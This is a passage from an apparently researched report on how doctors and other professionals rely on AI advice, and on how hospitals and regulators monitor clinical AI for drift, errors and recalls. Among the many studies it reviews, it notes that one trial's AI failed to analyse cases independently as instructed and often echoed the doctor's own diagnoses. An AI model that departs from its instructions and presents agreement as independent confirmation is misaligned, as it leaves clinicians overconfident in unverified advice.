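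The Harvard-led study partly addresses this objection because it used real records instead of tidy summaries. But nurses and doctors had written those records, and the two doctors in the comparison could not see or question the patients. The study is good evidence that the model reads a record better than those two doctors did. It doesn't show that the model would do better than a doctor at the bedside, or that a doctor who checked the model's answers would make those answers worse.

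Doctors can also be good at catching AI errors when they have something to check the AI's advice against. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of responses from an AI called AMIE contained clinically significant hallucinations, such as a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. Doctors who oversaw the AI caught most of these, and the doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations that nobody noticed.

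A cardiologist can check a claim about a scan against the report in a few seconds, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again. Sánchez suggests that this difference is why AI has helped more with finding polyps and tumours than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea. If Sánchez is right, the argument against oversight is strongest where the AI has all the relevant facts and the doctor cannot quickly check its answer.

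### From experiments to practice

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in a well-run hospital. Its error rate was 30% for the test mammograms in Dratsch's study, 43% for the X-rays, 38% in the Spanish simulation and 50% for one group in Pakistan. Researchers need many errors because rare ones are hard to study. If 2% of the suggestions had been wrong, Dratsch's 27 radiologists, who each read 40 test cases, would have seen only about 22 wrong suggestions between them.

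This could make the experiments understate or overstate how often doctors follow wrong advice. Mistakes are rare in practice, so doctors may be less suspicious there than in an experiment with many mistakes, and may follow wrong advice more often. But a doctor who has used one system for a year may know which kinds of image confuse it, which a volunteer cannot learn in an hour. Most of the experiments also gave no feedback, so they cannot show whether doctors get better at telling good advice from bad.

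Participants' decisions also could not harm a real patient. In practice, a doctor who doubts a suggestion can order another test, ask a colleague or tell the patient to come back next week. She may also be tired, behind schedule and worried about having to explain why she ignored the software. Experiments with a countdown reproduce only a small part of these conditions.

Evidence from screening programmes suggests that radiologists can be far less deferential to AI than Dratsch's volunteers were. In the MASAI trial, they did not recall most of the women whom the software rated at highest risk, despite their instructions. In the PRAIM study, they rejected more than half of the software's alerts about mammograms they had judged normal. Most of the women those alerts concerned did not have cancer, so rejecting the alerts was often right. Neither study shows how often radiologists missed a cancer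 because the software had called the mammogram low-risk. The British eye-tracking study suggests that hospitals should worry about this error most.

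## What brings reliance closer to a system's accuracy

A remedy for over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 90% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. A warning then cuts acceptance of both kinds to 70%. The doctors now reject 2 more wrong recommendations, but also 18 more right ones. A useful remedy has to help people tell right advice from wrong, which is harder than making them cautious.

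*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or both. Interventions improved people's reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two of the 22 studied people with expertise in the subject or in AI, and most concerned education, business or leisure, so the results may not carry over to radiologists or fire dispatchers.

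### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence score gives the chance that a particular answer is right, so users can follow answers with high scores and rethink the rest. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on half of its cases and 65% on the other half, and a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time on both. She is right in 80% of cases if she always follows the AI, and in 85% if she follows it only when its score is 95% and otherwise uses her own judgment.

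She gains this much only if the scores are accurate, she knows how accurate she is, and she does better than the AI where it is weak. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. When participants saw confidence scores, their reliance followed the AI's accuracy more closely, but their final answers did not become more accurate. One likely reason is that they and the AI struggled with the same cases. Raees and Papangelis also list displays of uncertainty among the interventions with no clear effect.

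Chatbots can reduce over-reliance on their wrong answers by expressing doubt, though the effect may depend on the wording. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions. When the AI's answers began with "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the AI less and answered more accurately. An impersonal phrase ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been chance. Sánchez suspects that chatbots' usual fluent, assured language increases over-reliance, but found no study that tested this directly.

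### Explanations and heat maps

In medical imaging, an explanation is often a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. A doctor who sees that the software reacted to a surgical clip instead of the lung can ignore its diagnosis.

Software that explains its answers with heat maps produces one for every answer, right or wrong. A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only to the extent that right answers come with one more often than wrong answers do. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, seeing one raises the odds to 4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If only 20% of its wrong answers came with one, the odds would rise to 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. A doctor who assumes that wrong answers seldom come with a convincing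 explanation, when most of them do, will trust wrong advice more than if she had seen no explanation.

Heat maps explain a diagnosis by showing where the software found something, but they do not show whether it interpreted the finding correctly. A map centred on a shadow in the lung can look the same whether the software labelled the shadow pneumonia or a tumour. Liu and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong advice. They also report that people defer more as advice becomes harder to check.

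*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only if they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Participants had to find the way out of a maze. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line goes through a wall.

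A box around a possible polyp is similarly easy to check. A list of the factors behind a sepsis score is less helpful, because the doctor still has to work out whether the patient has sepsis.

#### Visible working steps

Some newer AI systems are "agentic", meaning here that they use tools such as a guideline search or a clinical calculator while working on an answer, and show the user each step. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. A model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard drug. The agentic system found a guideline that warns against adenosine in such patients and correctly recommended verapamil. A doctor could check the recommendation by reading the guideline, which is quicker than remembering every drug that is dangerous in asthma.

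Three American physicians reviewed 315 cases, mostly from exams and textbooks, each with a medical image. For each case, they ranked three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. One came from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, one from o3 without them, and one from the older GPT-4o. The researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and a right answer not ranked first as aversion.

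| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 110 of 315 | about 70 of 315 |
| Over-reliance, as a share of wrong answers | 23.9% (49 of about 205) | 27.4% (67 of about 245) |
| Aversion, as a share of right answers | 4.6% (5 of about 110) | 52.9% (37 of about 70) |

The ranking method probably produced much of the very large difference in aversion. Only one answer could come first, so when both versions of o3 were right, at least one of them counted as distrusted. The method also inflated over-reliance, because one answer had to come first even when all three were wrong.

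The study also cannot separate the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of better answers, because the tools changed both. Showing physicians the same answers with and without the steps would have separated the two effects. The physicians also only ranked answers and did not treat patients. For a hospital, a more relevant figure is that 49 of the 154 agentic answers physicians ranked first, nearly a third, were wrong.

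Physicians trusted the agentic system's reasoning in 265 cases, most often because it cited guidelines and research (119 cases). But doctors in the citation experiment adopted far more wrong advice when it came with a citation, which suggests that many people don't open the reference. Even opening it may not be enough, because in 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the reasoning, the system had misapplied real evidence. A reader can notice that error only by comparing the source with the patient.

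Whether people check an AI system's output may depend on their experience. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a study of 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics who used a system that showed its reasoning. Senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising the reasoning, while juniors used it to structure their own analysis. A junior who builds on wrong reasoning may struggle to notice the error.

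### Stating known limits

Another remedy is to tell people in advance where a system fails. In the skin-lesion experiment with 418 British adults, Ventura and colleagues compared five introductions to the AI. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each and was told that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result even though the lesion was the same.

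Only this warning had any effect compared with no examples, and the effect was inconsistent. It appeared in about half of the comparisons between participants' ratings of single predictions and the AI's performance, but not in ratings of the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. The 15 cases a participant happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely trust in single predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction accounted for about another 3%.

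The warning may have had little effect because it didn't tell participants which predictions to doubt. People can act more easily on a limit if they can tell when it applies, as with the ECMWF AI model's weakness at predicting storm strength.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hospitals can also make doctors commit to an answer before the AI's advice appears. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. A doctor who has written down her own diagnosis cannot anchor on the AI's and will notice if the two disagree.

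*AI Watchdog* reports that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, and Raees and Papangelis list them among the interventions that helped. Stricter versions improve decisions but make the software less pleasant to use. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

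Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. But *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors who decided first sometimes gave up correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones.

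An essay in Time recommends the same order for an FDA-cleared tool that looks for swelling and small bleeds in brain scans. A Duke University team found that the tool helped expert radiologists find these signs but raised false alarms. The team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully before using the tool as a second opinion.

#### A trial of first and second opinions

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before they answered with showing it afterwards. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases from the earlier trial in which GPT-4 had given doctors no clear benefit. This time, a customised GPT-4 compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own, showed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each. The 27 physicians in the first-opinion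 group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The 43 in the second-opinion group answered using ordinary reference sources, showed the AI their answers, and could then revise them.

The average score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The trial did not settle which order is better overall, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

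Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored without AI. That figure comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so their improvement may partly reflect a second chance to think. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians in that group improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the doctors alone, so an arrangement that made doctors follow it more would tend to raise their scores. With a weaker AI, the same arrangement could lower their scores, so the result doesn't show that doctors in general should see AI advice first. The trial did not report separately how often doctors followed right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether either order helped them tell right advice from wrong.

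Going second also affected the AI. It was told to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen the doctor's answers, the figure was 3%. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would therefore become overconfident. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models from five developers and found that a clinician's reasoning could make the models' advice better or worse.

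A hospital could keep the doctor and the AI from anchoring on each other's answers by giving the AI only the patient's information and hiding its answer until the doctor has recorded hers. Software that reads scans already works without the doctor's opinion, so the hospital would only need to delay showing the result.

### Letting the system abstain

A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them fall among the 200 cases where it is least certain. If it abstains on those 200, its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, or 40 errors in the remaining 800 cases. Patients benefit only if doctors do better on those 200 cases without the AI's advice than with it. The screen also has to make clear that the AI has given no opinion, because a doctor could mistake an unmarked scan for an all-clear.

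People may also respond differently to an AI's advice if it sometimes abstains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they received, but tended to make others less likely to accept it.

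When the AI always gave advice, experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on. Letting the AI abstain reduced this decline. The researchers think experts tire of weighing each recommendation against their own judgement. They cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found AI tools so demanding that they stopped using the results.

The AI in the experiment abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so better advice cannot explain the effect. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment could not test whether abstention makes people follow wrong advice less often. Abstention is mainly a way to reduce experts' under-reliance, if it works for doctors as it did for people who thought they were good with money.

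### Training with failures, and feedback

Instructors can let trainees see the AI fail before they use it on real cases. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but still did not check everything they should have.

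There is little comparable evidence from medicine. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in AI, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Ventura and colleagues found no difference between showing confident and unconfident predictions, but an unconfident prediction can be correct, and seeing a couple of examples is much less than taking a training course. Cusacovich and colleagues point to research suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models after general training in AI, but such training is different from learning to spot a particular system's mistakes.

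Regular feedback lets people learn from real cases which advice to doubt. *The Confidence Equation*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings, received an AI's advice and then learned how accurate both had been. Over three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and became more accurate. But they still adjusted their estimates too little after seeing the advice, since those who moved further towards it had smaller errors.

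People who received feedback sometimes relied more on a good adviser, but the studies do not show that they learned when to reject its advice. Practice alone may also have improved their estimates. The researchers recommend training in which staff see the AI succeed and see it fail badly, but they do not report testing this training.

Hurricane forecasters get this kind of feedback after every storm, but most doctors do not. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor who uses it 50 times a week encounters about one error a week. If she learns the outcome for only a tenth of her patients, she discovers about one error every ten weeks. A department could collect the errors its doctors discover and show them to everyone, along with some cases in which the AI was right and a doctor overruled it.

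### Why a trust survey is not enough

Surveys of staff trust are an easy but poor way for an institution to find out whether any of these remedies worked. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* found that reliance often stays the same when people report less trust, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

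A survey can therefore mislead managers. After training, staff may say they are more sceptical but still follow just as much wrong advice, and an explanation they like may make them follow more of it. In Everett's trial, some doctors' decisions got worse, yet 96% of the first-opinion group and 97% of the second-opinion group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

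To measure reliance, a hospital can record a doctor's answer before she sees the AI's advice, the advice itself, her final answer and, once it is known, the correct diagnosis. It can then calculate how often right advice corrected a wrong answer and how often wrong advice overturned a right one. A remedy succeeds if it raises the first figure or lowers the second without making the other much worse. Staff surveys can still show why people avoid a tool, for instance because it takes too long to open.

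### Is calibration the right target?

Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust is often the wrong goal, so better measurement would not solve the problem. They distinguish "small-world" decisions, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" decisions, in which some are unknown or unknowable. In their view, calibration assumes that someone can tell whether the AI was right, and that the standard for judging it and the user's goals and options all stay fixed. They think these assumptions fail for large-world decisions, and that researchers often hide this by turning such decisions into artificial small-world ones.

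The objection about correctness is weaker for repeated decisions than for single ones. An agency can check its system's flood probabilities against past floods, even though it cannot check each evacuation. It cannot use past floods to decide how much a life or a lost week's wages should count in the cost-loss rule. Benk and Sokol similarly argue that attempts to rescue calibration with decision theory work only once somebody has settled such values.

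Everett's trial supports the objection about a stable standard. If a chatbot's diagnosis changes with what the doctor tells it, two doctors with the same patient may get advice of different quality, and neither can rely on a single published accuracy figure. This matters much less for software that reads a scan without the doctor's input.

The trial also shows how AI can change the options a doctor considers. The AI suggested seven next steps, partly to broaden the doctors' thinking, while the doctors had to give three. If it mentions a useful test that a doctor had not considered, it has helped her even if she rejects its diagnosis, but a count of accepted and rejected advice would not show this. Only the final diagnosis had a predefined right answer. The graders used their own judgement for everything else, so the scores partly measure agreement with experts.

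Benk and Sokol would rather have people and AI work out goals, options and uncertainties together, and would judge a decision by how well the person made it as well as by its result. They admit this is hard to accept when the result is bad, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. They have not tested the proposal, and if a hospital adopted it in place of calibration, its doctors could discuss treatment thoughtfully and still keep accepting wrong X-ray results.

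They do not say trust is irrelevant. An emergency agency can use both approaches for the same flood. It can compare how much its staff rely on the forecast with how accurate the forecast has been, and separately review whether officials considered opening shelters or moving only hospital patients before ordering everyone to leave.

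## How institutions find out whether a system still works

An agency can tell whether its staff rely on a forecast too much or too little only if it keeps measuring the forecast's accuracy. A test before purchase covers the software, equipment and patients of that year, and all of them change. An institution therefore has to keep comparing the system's output with what happened afterwards, including in cases the system did not flag.

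The National Hurricane Center can check a forecast's accuracy within days of issuing it, but checking breast screening software takes far longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammogram software on British women. It counted cancers over the 39 months after each mammogram, because Britain invites women only every three years. If such software got worse in January 2027, a screening service would not have a complete count of that year's missed cancers until spring 2031.

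A system built for rare disasters may never face a real one. A town that floods badly once a century on average has about an 18% chance of such a flood in any 20 years, so it will probably replace its flood software without learning whether it would have worked. Researchers can partly solve this by combining results from many towns, because 1,000 towns with the same risk have about ten such floods a year in total, although one storm may cause several. Earthquake systems are harder to test. Small earthquakes are frequent, but good results on them do not show that a system would cope with one like the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey, when Google's phone alerts failed.

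### How many cases it takes

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people a year for a cancer that 0.6% of them have, and its software has been catching 90% of cancers. The clinic sees 60 cancers a year, and the software misses about six. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it will miss about 12. But the number of misses also varies by chance from year to year. The standard error is the typical size of this variation in the measured sensitivity:

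standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the usual sensitivity and n is the number of cancers. With a usual sensitivity of 90% and 60 cancers, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 60), or 3.9 percentage points, so a ten-point fall is about 2.6 standard errors. Researchers usually take a difference of more than two standard errors seriously. A clinic that screens 2,000 people sees only 12 cancers, so the same fall is about 1.2 standard errors.

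| Screens a year | Cancers | Missed at 90% sensitivity | Missed at 80% | Fall to 80%, in standard errors | Fall to 85%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 6 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 300 | 30 | 60 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The clinic with 10,000 screens could investigate whenever the software missed 11 or more cancers in a year. It would investigate needlessly about one year in 30 and would notice a fall to 80% about two times in three. With a similar rule of four or more misses, the small clinic would notice the same fall only about one time in five.

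A large regional screening programme or hospital chain can therefore monitor sensitivity using only its own data. A clinic with 10,000 screening exams can just about detect a large fall in sensitivity, but could easily miss a smaller one. Small clinics need to pool their data with others, as do most single hospitals if the disease is rare.

Pooling results can also hide a fault. If five small clinics combine their results and the software gets worse at only one of them, their joint sensitivity falls from 90% to 88%, a drop of about half a standard error. Analysts should therefore also compare results by scanner and software version. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations, and that privacy, technical and organisational problems also hinder it. It expects developers to track drift and hospitals to monitor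 how the software affects their work. A developer with hundreds of customers can easily pool results, but has a commercial reason to play down bad ones.

Even a large programme may have too few cases to check how well the software works for a particular group of patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that overall accuracy can stay stable while a system performs poorly for some ethnic groups. Kelly and colleagues studied nearly 116,000 women, but only 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity. The software's sensitivity for this group could plausibly have matched the first human reader's or been up to 16 percentage points lower.

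### New scanners and changed patients

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time caused by changes in patients, equipment or practice. In the British study, the software would have recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one model of machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model from the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports a similar problem with another algorithm on three devices. Setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

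Kelly and colleagues used older mammograms, some from 2016, to set the thresholds at which their AI software would recall women. In 2023 they ran the software at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still distinguished women with cancer from those without about as well as before, so it needed a new threshold rather than retraining.

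The researchers noticed this quickly because recall rates can be measured without waiting for patients' outcomes. Even a clinic with 2,000 screens a year could have spotted the newer scanner's effect, which would have raised its recalls over two months from about 21 to 36. But recall rates would probably not reveal a fall in sensitivity. In a clinic with 10,000 screens a year, a fall from 90% to 80% would remove only about six of some 630 annual recalls. Recall rates in London also varied widely from week to week, which makes small changes harder to see.

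A risk score used by the VA, the US veterans' health service, drifted in a different way. It estimates how likely each of more than five million patients is to enter hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to the records of five successive years. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% went into hospital or died after being scored in 2016, compared with 14.3% in 2020. The researchers estimate that this meant 18,288 more false positives. They found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic.

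The score had hardly become worse at finding high-risk patients. It caught about 48% of deaths and hospital stays in both years, but the share of patients who died or were hospitalized fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, perhaps because patients avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Since the VA always flags the top tenth of patients, that decline alone would have cut the positive predictive value to about 14.4%. The VA could reduce false positives by flagging fewer patients, but it would then miss more of those who need help.

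### When treatment makes a good alarm look false

Doctors who act on an alarm may prevent the event it predicted, and the hospital may then count the alarm as false. Suppose software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in 20 of the 40. Only the other 20 alarms look correct, so the software's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If treatment had prevented all 40 cases, it would have appeared to be 0%.

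Retraining on these records can make the problem worse. The new model will give such patients lower scores, because most of them did well, and doctors may then stop treating them in time. Conversely, if doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because the software predicts that she will die, her death makes the prediction look right.

When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome and make the prediction hard to check. Once a crew has put out a fire, for example, nobody can check a forecast of how far it would have spread. Weather services don't have this problem, because evacuating a town does not change a hurricane's path. The problem also matters less for detection than for prediction, because doctors and fire crews can usually confirm a cancer or a fire before they act on it.

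A hospital can partly avoid the distortion by using evidence from before treatment, such as a blood culture taken before the first antibiotics. It could also withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, who would get the usual care, and compare predictions with outcomes in that group. Withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once there is good evidence that they help.

### Cases the system did not flag

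A hospital that follows up only flagged patients will overestimate its software's sensitivity. In the British study, sensitivity was 91% when researchers counted only cancers that doctors had found at screening, but 54% when they also counted cancers that appeared later, including at the next screening. Some of those later cancers were probably invisible or absent on the first mammogram, so 54% understates how well the software finds cancers that a reader could have detected.

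When a disease is rare, checking a random sample of unflagged patients finds few of the cases the software missed. In the clinic with 60 cancers, the six that the software misses are among more than 9,000 unflagged people. If radiologists re-read 500 of those scans, they would find 0.3 missed cancers on average. The clinic would do better to link its records to a cancer registry and re-read mainly the scans that scored just below the threshold.

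*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends similar sampling for a newer arrangement, in which one AI judges the output of another and can reject it before it reaches a patient. Clinicians should review random and high-risk samples of both accepted and rejected outputs. Checking whether they agree with the judge is not enough, because its scoring rules may not cover the harm the clinicians are looking for.

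### Software updates

A system can also change because its maker updates it. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of FDA-approved radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software version updates. Products built on generative AI often also depend on another company's technology, which that company may update after the product goes on sale, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

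An update can improve the average result and still change what happens to many patients. In the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions by Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), 23 of the 200 mammograms that preceded interval cancers moved into the top-scoring group after the update and 24 moved out, so the number in that group hardly changed. If a programme gave only top-scoring mammograms two readers, those 24 would have lost their second reader.

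A weekly count of top scores would barely reveal the update, because their share rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. A hospital can instead run the same few hundred old scans with known diagnoses through the software every month. Any change in their scores must come from the software or its settings, and the hospital will notice it even if nobody announced an update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends the same check for an AI judge. It adds that fixed cases cannot show whether a system still suits the current mix of patients, so clinicians need to review new cases as well.

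### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Most American hospitals with predictive AI say they have tested its accuracy, but few have described in detail how they monitor it. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the programme at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 radiology algorithms of its own into use. Most of them outline or measure organs or process images, and do not make diagnoses. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. The checks follow three timetables:

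- Every day, automatic emails tell technical staff about crashes and high memory use, and doctors and imaging specialists can report wrong results.
- Every week, the team compares the number of runs, failures, scanner settings and patients' characteristics with earlier values. It gets an alert when a new model of scanner appears.
- Every year, the team reviews each algorithm's failures and asks its users for their opinions. The clinic's radiology AI committee requires these reviews.

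The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. One, which traces nerve pathways in brain scans, no longer received scans because the description attached to the images had changed. The team changed the rules that send images to it. A change to the clinic's computer systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The clinic retired that algorithm because another model already did similar work.

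A third problem involved an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. It kept failing, and each report seemed to describe a different fault. In a yearly review, the team looked at the failures together and found that most came from a new type of CT scanner that produces larger images with thinner slices. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes when the algorithm failed, compared with 19 when it worked. The team stopped sending those images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

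Mayo's programme is much better at finding software that has stopped than software that has become less accurate. Staff have to notice most wrong results themselves, although for three algorithms the team can compare the output with outlines that specialists have corrected. Mayo also controls its own software, whereas most hospitals depend on a supplier to change theirs. Even at Mayo, serious monitoring began only in spring 2024, more than four years after the first algorithm went into use.

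#### Who may switch it off

Cook and colleagues name the committee that requires the reviews, but do not say who may switch off an algorithm in an emergency. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the committee for clinical AI deactivated Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Patients with COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alerts.

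A committee can make decisions that can wait a week, but if software starts to flag every patient on a Saturday night, somebody on duty needs the authority to suspend it and instructions for working without it. A hospital can also decide in advance when staff will suspend a tool, for example if its alerts double within a day and nobody can explain why.

### Recalls and reports of harm

In principle, regulators can pool the experience of thousands of hospitals. The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 943 such reports, filed between 2010 and 2023, to a set of 823 AI devices. A blood-glucose monitor and a machine that identifies bacteria accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers say that fewer than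 five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this is inconsistent with their own breakdown, in which the four most-reported types of device make up only 82%.

Many of the reports are also of little use. All of them omit the location of the event, and 73% omit whether a health professional reported it. Two reports record deaths, but in both cases the person who called the company did not indicate that the device was responsible. The form has categories for death, injury and malfunction, and drift fits none of them well. A doctor can report one wrong result, but cannot tell from one patient that sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. A short list of reports is therefore poor evidence that a system still works.

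Recalls provide somewhat better evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times by November 2024. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

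Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903 in a different dataset that ended in August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but this gap was much less certain once the researchers allowed for other differences. They single out devices with missing information about studies as riskier, but even for these the plausible range includes no added risk.

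Ren and colleagues also found that companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, since it has no battery to overheat, but companies can also fix it with updates that they do not call recalls. The most common problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled products, was how people used the device. Better accuracy tests before sale might not have prevented this.

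European authorities publish manufacturers' safety notices, and Ren and colleagues found 179 notices covering 39 of the 903 devices. Sixteen devices appeared both in these notices and in the FDA's database of reports, and companies had recalled eight of them. A hospital in Europe or the United States could learn something from the other region's records, though 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source.

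### What regulators have asked for

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper argues that manufacturers and hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for a loss of accuracy, using methods that need few confirmed diagnoses. The London mammograms show why the two need separate tests, since the data had changed but the software still ranked women about as well as before.

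The FDA has moved towards expecting more monitoring, but mostly through draft guidance and requests for comment. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan to find and respond to changes in performance, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Later that year it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices in use. It noted that developers mostly test on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency said the request did not signal any proposed or final expectations (Covington, 2025).

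In a discussion paper on generative AI published in August, the FDA (2026) raises the possibility that manufacturers would have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product, according to The National Law Review. The agency is taking comments until 19 October. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

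In the discussion paper, the FDA also considers accepting more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if manufacturers monitor it more closely afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). This could get useful tools to patients sooner, and closer monitoring could catch some faults that only appear in use. But the current reports would not reveal a gradual fall in sensitivity, and most small hospitals see too few cases to detect one themselves. Before accepting less evidence, the FDA should at least require the manufacturer to collect outcomes from many hospitals, including outcomes for patients its software did not flag.

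## Loss of skills, data and alternatives

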